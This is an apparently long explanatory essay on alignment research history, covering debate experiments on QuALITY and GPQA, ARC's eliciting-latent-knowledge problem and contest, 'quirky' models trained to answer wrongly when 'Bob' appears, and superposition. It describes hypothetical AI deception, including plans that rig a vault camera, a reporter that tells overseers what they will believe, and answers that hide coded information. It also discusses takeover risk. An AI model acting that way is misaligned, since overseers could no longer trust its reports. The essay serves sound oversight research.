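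The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also had to exclude two of the ten people hired, because the experiment needed judges who were weaker than the model. Without the model's help, one scored 84 percent on MMLU and the other 89 percent on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above the model. They seemed to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Even a hard exam therefore doesn't guarantee that the judges will be weak enough.

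### Hidden passages and Google-proof questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues at New York University (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand long documents. They hired 22 writers to read texts of about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and write questions about them. One group of checkers then had 45 seconds to search the text for each answer, and another group read the whole text without a time limit. Writers earned a bonus when most of the timed checkers got a question wrong and most of the untimed checkers got it right. About half of the final 6,737 questions met this standard. At $9.10 per question, the set cost roughly $61,000.

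Pang and colleagues took the hurried readers' mistakes as evidence that a question required more than a keyword search. The same mistakes make a question suitable for oversight research, because they show that a right answer exists and that a judge with too little time will fail to find it. Researchers soon ran debates on QuALITY in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read the passage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 did not help human judges. By 2023 debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding useful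 quotations, which is easier than exposing a bad argument. A judge who can't see the passage lacks information but may reason as well as the debaters.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) addresses this weakness with questions that are hard even for someone who can look things up. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside it. According to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, these outsiders were PhD candidates in other subjects.

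The outsiders got only 34 percent right, even though they could search the web and spent more than thirty minutes on each question. Guessing would give 25 percent. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, the specialists scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they recognized afterwards. The strongest system based on GPT-4 scored 39 percent at the time, which put it between the two groups, as Cotra's design requires.

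Rein and colleagues made GPQA for oversight experiments, and LabIndex, a directory of benchmarks, still mentions this purpose. Five of GPQA's eight authors, including Rein and Bowman, also published one of the hidden-passage debate experiments that month.

### A capability benchmark within a year

Hard questions with a reliable answer key are also a good way to compare models, and many more people wanted to do that than to study oversight. They mostly used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for difficulty and quality. When the research group Epoch AI opened a public site for tracking AI capabilities, Diamond was one of its first two benchmarks. Developers often quoted Diamond scores when they released new models, and when Epoch AI checked those scores against its own measurements, most agreed closely.

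In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored PhD-level specialists on GPQA Diamond, so the best models had scored between non-experts and experts for only about ten months after GPQA appeared. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 96.3 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI no longer runs new models on its *GPQA Diamond* benchmark because the scores are too close together to be informative.

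Such high scores also make the question set much less useful for its original purpose. A judge who always accepts GPT-6 Astra's answers will be right 96 percent of the time, which leaves almost no room for an oversight method to do better. An experimenter testing whether judges catch the model's real mistakes has only about seven to work with. Some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, since LabIndex cites an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the questions are invalid. Researchers can still tell a model to defend a wrong answer, but that doesn't test whether judges catch the mistakes it makes on its own.

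The non-experts' score is out of date as well. Anyone with web access can now ask a chatbot that knows the answer, so "Google-proof" no longer means that a non-expert will fail. Human judges without a chatbot would presumably still do badly. AI judges are more of a problem, because even a fairly old model may know the answers or have seen the questions in training.

### Three debate experiments in 2026

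Each of the following experiments had to deal with saturation. Elasky and colleagues found most of the available benchmarks saturated or full of labeling errors. They chose 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A strong model proposes an answer, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the alternative, consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

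Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31 percent under debate, where it mostly summarized what it had been told. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

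The critic's first statement produced all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. In complexity theory, however, debate gets its power from a long series of alternating statements. These tasks may have been too short to need one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, still used GPQA, along with two later sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They worked with older models and kept only the 620 cases where exactly one of two strong models was right, 227 of them from GPQA. The judges were two small models that answered 19.6 percent correctly on their own. After a debate in which each strong model had to defend its first answer, the judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers by coin toss. They were right 57.0 percent of the time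 when the strong models made their cases without responding to each other.

The most accurate method, at 62.1 percent, had the strong models cooperate. They looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607, so it is hard to call this oversight. The better model in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so a judge who always believed it would have done slightly better. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, but oversight is supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

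Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions, 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single AI advocate.

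The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the other group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but judging from the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. No outside expert checked the statements. The largest improvement came from combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

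The AI judges in the same study reacted very differently from one another. The table shows their results when they were not told to hold a particular belief, beside the results of the other two experiments.

| Study | Judge | Debate compared with | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | three AI judges | one model defending its answer | +7 to +16 |
| Elasky and colleagues | two other AI judges | one model defending its answer | no clear change |
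| Jiang and colleagues | two small AI judges | two models arguing separately | −7.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | people | their own earlier answers | +16.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | its own earlier answers | +5.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | its own earlier answers | −6.3 (not significant) |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | its own earlier answers | −24.8 |

### Why the results disagree

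The first difference between the experiments is how much the judges already knew. The model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered about 85 percent of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had little to learn from it and might be talked out of a right answer. The human judges mostly didn't know the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge is missing, which would also explain the good results when passages were hidden from the judge.

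A judge can also be too weak to benefit from debate. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, served as a judge in two of the studies and did no better than chance at choosing between two well-argued answers. Its accuracy was 47.5 percent after debates about the statements and averaged about 47 percent across the debates on expert-level questions. This fits the finding that debate works only when the judge can check the critic's objections, although that finding comes from an experiment with different models and tasks.

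The rules also affect what the judge can learn. The critic in the programming and puzzle experiment could agree with the proposer, so whether it agreed was evidence for the judge. When a model has to defend its first answer to the end, the judge never learns whether it would have changed its answer. The models often changed their answers when allowed to. In the cooperative method, half of GPT-4o's recorded changes were from a wrong answer to the right one, and more than a third were from the right answer to a wrong one.

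Finally, the studies compared debate with different alternatives. Debate can beat a lone advocate more easily than two independent ones, because two advocates who disagree at least warn the judge that something is in dispute. So the results contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. Debate seems to help a judge who doesn't know the answer but can follow the arguments, though none of these experiments tested it on problems long enough to require the full protocol.

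They also give no evidence about questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They could measure which debater persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right. Many of the decisions people want AI systems to help with are like this.

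### Whether capability researchers would have built the same questions

People who wanted to measure or improve what models can do made most of the sets described here: MMLU, QuALITY, ARC-AGI-2 and the programming problems. Only GPQA and the 100 pairs of statements were made for oversight. Researchers turned an ordinary reading test into an oversight experiment just by hiding the passage or setting a time limit. Without QuALITY, they could have done the same with another reading test, perhaps with somewhat worse questions.

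GPQA is a harder case. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, appeared fourteen months after it, in January 2025. SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, followed a month later. Even without GPQA, difficult expert questions with an answer key would clearly have existed by then, and perhaps sooner, because GPQA met some of the demand for them.

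But these sets don't include a measurement of how badly skilled outsiders do, because people who compare models don't need one. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models got wrong. Oversight research needs nearly the opposite, because a judge can learn little from debaters who don't know the answer either.

Someone could add the missing measurement later. Bowman and colleagues did this on a small scale for MMLU, and believed they were the first to give its questions to human participants. Doing it for a set the size of GPQA would take about 670 hours if three people spent half an hour on each question. At the $20 an hour Bowman's participants earned, it would cost about $13,000, and perhaps several times that with PhD candidates. Any large laboratory could afford it, but probably only someone interested in oversight would think to pay for it.

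A reasonable guess is that without GPQA, equally hard questions would have arrived about a year later, and questions with a known failure rate for people outside the field somewhat later still. That is a long delay, because GPQA became too easy for the best models within ten months. To do the same job, a substitute arriving in January 2025 would have needed harder questions. Even so, the loss to oversight research would probably have been modest, because researchers could have used older models as debaters, as Jiang and colleagues did in 2026, or written a hundred questions of their own.

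## Oversight: eliciting latent knowledge as a worst-case problem

Debate depends on AI systems putting what they know into words. But a system can make accurate predictions from knowledge it has never had to express, and training it to talk about that knowledge may only teach it to repeat what people already believe. Paul Christiano, who had helped state debate as a problem in complexity theory, turned to this difficulty in 2021. He didn't expect a proof of safety, so he worked to a looser standard.

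### Proposing an algorithm and looking for its failure

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. One such story, however unlikely, is enough for him to reject the proposal. He also rejects proposals that would make the system much less capable or much more expensive than its rivals.

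The stories also have to hold up under scrutiny. In one, an AI system predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, and never needs a concept like "person" that its supervisors could ask about. Christiano noticed that this is impossible as stated, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the story still works if the system uses merely unfamiliar concepts instead of simulating atoms, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

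Christiano gave three reasons for working this way. It is often quicker to think of one failure than to find out how an algorithm behaves in practice. A method that has to work everywhere must also work in simple or extreme cases, which are easier to reason about. And a method that passes should keep working however AI develops. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple cases in which misalignment looks inevitable, which would also be useful.

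Christiano admitted that the problem statement was "incredibly imprecise", because it doesn't define what counts as a plausible story or which assumptions an algorithm may rely on. He cited early modern cryptography as a precedent, since researchers there told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of security. But nobody can specify a story about the world completely, the way a mathematician can specify a difficult graph. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how good a story has to be, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Under this standard, it is easy to reject a proposal but very hard to be sure that one has passed.

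### The diamond and the camera

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, applied the method to one problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good.

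A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the resulting video would look as good as one of a foiled robbery. Yet the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The problem is to extract that information in a form people can understand.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions about what is going on. People train it on situations simple enough that they are confident of the answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's own picture of events into human concepts. The human simulator answers with what it works out a person watching the video would believe.

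| What happens | What the camera shows | "Is the diamond there?" Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief rigs the camera perfectly and takes the diamond | diamond | no | yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, which can't help in training because the people labeling the examples would be fooled as well. On examples that people can label correctly, both reporters get the same score. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

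Better-informed people could label harder cases, and debate is one way to inform them. Christiano and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly. Acquiring knowledge through ordinary training may take less computation than acquiring it through anything resembling science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Since a solution is allowed only a little more computation than the original system, the predictor could contain knowledge that its supervisors don't have enough computation to acquire.

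### A penalty for late answers

One proposed fix relies on the order of the predictor's computations. Suppose the predictor simulates events in 100 steps and produces the video at the end, and training penalizes the reporter for every step it waits before answering. A thief puts a false screen in front of the camera at step 20 and takes the diamond at step 30. At step 90 the screen rips, which reveals the theft to a viewer. The direct translator can answer "stolen" at step 30, but the human simulator can't determine what the viewer will believe until step 90, so the penalty seems to favor honesty.

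The counterexample is a reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Suppose that in some training example, the predictor computes by step 40 that people will see a diamond and by step 60 that the diamond is safe. Answering at step 40 is right and 20 steps faster, so training rewards this shortcut. Later a very skilled thief rigs the camera at step 20, planning to steal the diamond at step 60 if nobody will be able to tell. At step 20 the predictor has already computed what people will believe, so the reporter answers "safe".

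The step numbers are invented, but the argument comes from the report. It shows only that the penalty doesn't rule out this reporter, not that training would produce it. Under the worst-case standard, that is enough for a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues tested several other fixes the same way, including penalties for complexity and for inconsistent answers. They found none that works in every case, though they thought some might still be made to work.

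They also say that, in a solution, the new system must run about as fast as the original, predict about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another. They have no formal definition of "knows", so they use only counterexamples in which nobody would seriously dispute that the system knew better, and they say that there will have been considerable progress by the time such disputes arise. The report therefore has the same limitation as the 2015 shutdown paper.

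The problem wasn't a new discovery either, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had described similar problems in the previous ten years. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem is hard. The pair of reporters is probably the most valuable part, because anyone with a new proposal can immediately ask which of the two it would produce.

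### What the prize contest recruited

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) followed the report with a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could earn $5,000 just by handling every counterexample published so far. The largest prizes, of $50,000, were for promising ideas that ARC had not considered or that required a new idea to defeat.

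By the deadline in mid-February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, as Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC described a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. Three of them show the range:

| Proposal | Why it might favor honesty | Counterexample |
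|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system with some task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter passes on the information in code, through made-up answers about things nobody can check |
| Penalize answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | The human simulator's answer flips suddenly when tampering becomes just too fast to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large meaning |
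| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Small updates should preserve honesty | A stronger predictor may start to model the world in an entirely new way, so staying honest takes a large update |

ARC was surprised by how similar the proposals were. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The results list sixteen individuals or teams that proposed versions of the first idea in the table. This is an unusually clear case of Merton's multiple discoveries, and it suggests that once someone has stated a problem this well, many others can come up with the first ideas for solving it.

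The sixteen were not fully independent, since people discussed the problem in public and some had talked to ARC beforehand. Researchers very rarely put a number on how much they owe to someone else, but one who had won a prize for work done before the contest estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. In the discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he says he suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money, and believes that ARC did.

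The contest also shows roughly how many people a worst-case problem statement can attract. In the first round, 25 people sent 30 distinct proposals, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. If that ratio held for all 197 proposals, about 160 people took part. If the average proposal took 25 hours, which is only a guess, the contest drew nearly 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half researcher-years.

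Far fewer than 160 of them were outsiders. The listed winners include Beth Barnes, who had run the debate experiments at OpenAI, and Victoria Krakovna, who later wrote about shutdown. Winners Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky had discussed the report with its authors before it came out. The prizes and public encouragement also helped attract people to the statement. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, for example, argued that entrants didn't need to be very technical to learn something from the contest.

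Even so, the response was large for an unsolved theoretical problem, and well above the combined total for the two later AI Alignment Awards contests. Readers can understand the vault without mathematics, and ARC offered money for partial progress. The published results don't show how many entrants were still working on such problems a year later, which would be a better measure of recruitment. At least one entrant, Jacob Hilton, who was on the list for another idea, did eventually work on them and became ARC's vice president of research.

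### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A worst-case problem statement doesn't specify an experiment. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that the problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into an experiment on current models. Experimenters needed a model that demonstrably knows the right answer and gives a wrong one.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) produced this situation with little effort. Its method, CCS, searches a model's internal activity, without using labeled answers, for a signal that behaves like truth by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. To test it, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the mistakes. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose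 from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so this was a fairly weak test.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a network's internal activity whether an answer is true, and tested them in the contexts where the models answer wrongly.

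They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's own output scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.1 with him, the probe would score about 0.81 with him. The probe recovered 75 percent of the gap on questions harder than those used to train it. A separate method, which flags unusual internal activity, detected untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

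The harder questions are the closest match to the vault, because they test whether a probe trained on easy cases stays honest in difficult ones. That was the first strategy in the 2021 report, and the report rejected it. It worked fairly well here, but the experiment leaves out most of what makes the problem hard:

| Worst-case feature | Quirky models |
|---|---|
| The model's concepts may have no simple translation into human ones | A linear formula usually finds the answer |
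| People can't learn some facts even with AI help | The experimenters know every answer |
| Undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with the detectable kind | The same word marks every untruthful case |
| The model may work out what people will believe before it works out the truth | The model reproduces a fixed pattern of errors and has no observer to fool |

A method that fails on quirky models therefore probably won't solve the full problem, but success shows only that it can pass an easy version of the test. The models did make it possible to study the problem experimentally. On its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI, an open research group where two of the quirky models' authors worked, credits ARC with identifying the problem. *MechELK* (2026) still used quirky models more than two years later, although it describes them as a single set of 1,200 factual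 questions, which doesn't match the original twelve datasets.

Without Mallen and colleagues, someone else would probably have trained similar models within a year or so. The technique was ordinary fine-tuning, and anyone trying to build a lie detector for language models needed models like these. Experimenters would have been much less likely to come up with the human simulator on their own, because no model they could train was good enough at predicting what people would fail to notice.

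### The matching sampling principle

ARC later moved from the vault to the more basic question of how to predict what a network will do from its weights, the numbers set during training. Running the network on test inputs is often not enough. If it does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including such an input. A capable system might also recognize the tests.

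The matching sampling principle, as stated in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is the conjecture that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator (one based on analysis) performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture.

Analysis can be more accurate than random sampling for finding a single artificial neuron's average output. Suppose the neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the total is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Ten thousand random trials would typically miss this by about 0.03. In a deep network, later layers receive inputs that are neither normal nor independent,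 so ARC's method passes a summary from layer to layer, made up of averages, variances and more complicated statistics called cumulants. The summary is approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the method includes more cumulants.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed in theory and by experiment that this beats sampling for wide, untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The paper credits the general conjecture to Neyman and colleagues (2025). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues had funding from AISI's Alignment Project, as did the cryptographers who worked on oversight.

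The word "mechanistic" still has no exact definition. The informal rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles the behavior one has seen. ARC's example is the question of whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose that of a thousand numbers checked, 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. A sampler would estimate a surplus of 4 percent for even. A mechanistic estimator presumes by default that the two are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It counts only the forty extra cases it has seen, so it estimates a surplus of forty among about a billion numbers.

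The rest of the program is much less precise:

| Part of the program | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating the average output of random networks | exactly stated, and shown for wide, fairly shallow ones |
| Using the structure that training adds to a network | no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | a series of definite questions that ARC has barely started on |
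| Deciding what behavior to reward | the most neglected part |
| Detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons | no well-defined conjecture |

The last row is closest to the vault example, where a video looks good because someone has rigged the camera. ARC now has an exact problem, but it differs from the original one because a random network has no knowledge to elicit. Wehling's warning about selective specification applies here, although ARC's researchers know about the gap and chose random networks as a first step.

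The exact part made it possible to hold a contest that a computer can score, whereas researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to read and refute the 2022 proposals themselves. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked for programs that take a random network's weights and estimate its average outputs within a fixed budget of computation. The announcement describes earlier prizes as more educational or less central to ARC's work, which is another reason not to judge the 2022 contest only by whether anyone solved the problem.

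According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the challenge's first main phase tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, and ARC already knew that its method broke down as networks got deeper. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. The two phases offered $150,000 in prizes.

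jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey written with help from a language model, covers 67 forum topics and compares 147 leaderboard entries. One team improved ARC's approach enough to cut its error on the last layer by 77 percent, but the error was still about eight times that of a good sampling rule on the same networks. Another participant proved that, by one theoretical measure, no fixed rule of a broad class could beat an existing set of 66,048 test points by more than about 0.02 percent. Outsiders were therefore proving theorems about the problem within months, without needing ARC to tell them whether their ideas worked.

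These results count against ARC's current method more than against the principle, which is only that a good enough estimator exists. A contest cannot refute that principle, because the right estimator may be one nobody has thought of, but repeated failure by many capable people would be a reason to doubt it.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

The main objection is that a worst-case standard rejects methods that would work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". The quirky models are a possible example. A simple probe recovered most of their latent knowledge, but anyone following the 2021 method would have rejected the probe without testing it.

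Christiano's first reply addresses the objection that the models in his stories are unrealistic. Real networks are much messier than an orderly simulation of physics, but he expected them to do some of their computation in similarly simple ways. He had seen no proposal that works because a network is complicated, so he doubted that a proposal that fails on simple computation would succeed on complicated computation. This is a reasonable answer to people who dismiss a counterexample for being tidy. It is weaker against the probe, which works because trained models happen to store many facts in an accessible form. A method held to a worst-case standard can't rely on that regularity.

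His second reply is that such regularities may not last. Christiano and colleagues worry that a strategy suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, before anyone can develop another. The probe results can't settle this, because they come from models whose makers know all the answers.

In 2021 Christiano wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed at the same time, because he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work would matter. One commenter suggested a middle standard, which would reject a method only if failure is the most likely outcome. The probe would pass that standard for now, but applying it requires forecasting what future networks will be like, and Christiano had chosen the worst case partly to avoid doing that.

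By 2026 Christiano was defending the approach mainly as insurance. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, and ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He estimates that a few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which he considers an excellent result for a small group. In the comments, he grants that existing methods could probably scale in principle, and that people may still fail by applying them badly. He counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

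## Interpretability: superposition from observation to toy model

ARC tries to predict a network's behavior from its weights without first working out what the parts of the network mean. Most interpretability researchers start with the parts, and the natural first choice is the neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so people can't read a network's internal state like a checklist, as they could if each neuron responded to one recognizable thing. People noticed such neurons years before anyone stated exactly when a network would benefit from having them.

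### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The group, who worked at OpenAI, found many neurons with a clear function, such as detecting a curve at a certain angle, but also one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images they generated to excite this neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't responding to some subtle similarity between cats and cars.

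Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a place where the mixing seemed to begin. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can distinguish them, and the network has freed a neuron for something else. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They had a good example and a plausible explanation for it, but no way to calculate when the benefit of freeing neurons would outweigh the confusion between features.

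Several groups noticed the problem. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study found that neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Another group reported neurons with unrelated meanings in 2016, and two more did so in 2020, one of them finding an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The cat and car neuron in *Zoom In* had already appeared in a 2017 article by some of the same people. Without *Zoom In*, the field would still have known about polysemantic neurons, but it might have taken longer to treat them as a problem to solve.

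### Words with several senses

Arora, Li and colleagues had found something similar in 2016, in a simpler kind of system. Language software often represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. The word "tie" gets one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* showed that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had.

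Their theorem, which rests on a simplified model of how people produce text, also gives the weights. If a word has two senses and 60 percent of its uses have the first, its vector is about 0.6 times the first sense's vector plus 0.4 times the second's. To test this, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into invented ones, so that they knew both "senses", and learned the vectors again. With GloVe, a standard method, and 1,000 merged pairs, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs.

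Recovering the senses from the sum is harder, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, a technique that neuroscientists had applied to vision in the 1990s. They looked for a fixed set of about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is close to a sum of only a few of them. This method can find a direction for clothing because the same direction has to help explain "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie".

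In both word vectors and neurons, a short list of numbers holds a sum of several meanings, which can be separated because few are present at once. But senses of a word share a vector because the method allows only one per spelling, whereas InceptionV1 had a separate car neuron and then mixed its signal with others.

### Whether the two groups knew of each other

*Zoom In* doesn't cite the word-sense paper, and neither does the original version of the 2022 paper that formalized superposition. But Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, knew of the word-sense paper. In his 2016 blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector*, he cited Arora and colleagues and used sparse coding on two deeper networks, one that compresses pictures of faces and one that writes captions for photographs.

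Goh's directions for faces included sunglasses, lighting and facial hair. His results for captions were more surprising. The network's caption for a picture of a keyboard and some Lego figures mentioned only computer equipment, but its internal vector contained a direction for keyboards and another for skateboarders, apparently because it had misclassified the figures.

Goh ended by asking why such structure exists and how training produces it, a good example of Merton's specified ignorance. Nobody published an exact answer for about six years, although the question was public and needed no special equipment.

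The 2022 paper has an updated version on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. The updated version calls the word-sense paper the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that its authors know of, and says that the research on neurons ran in parallel with it. It also thanks two readers for pointing out related work missing from the original. The two lines of research were separate in print but had at least one person in common, and Goh had commented on a draft of the 2022 paper. It is safest to count them as partly independent.

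### A network small enough to understand

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out to show that superposition really happens and to find out when. Most of them were at Anthropic, including Chris Olah, who was first author on *Zoom In*. Nobody knows for certain what the features in a real network are, so the researchers invented features and trained small networks to store them.

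A feature here is one property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear. It is absent, with value 0, with a probability called its sparsity. Otherwise it has a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which determines how much an error on it costs. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

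*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The matrix *W* gives each feature a direction in the shorter list, and *W*ᵀ uses the same weights in reverse. The bias *b* is a set of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss, which is the sum over all features of

importance × (true value − recovered value)²

A network with five features to store and room for two numbers stores more of the features when they are sparser, meaning more often absent. If every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

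The smallest case, with two features and one stored number, shows why. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, both are equally important, and there is no bias. The network could give the features weights of +1 and −1, so that it stores the first minus the second.

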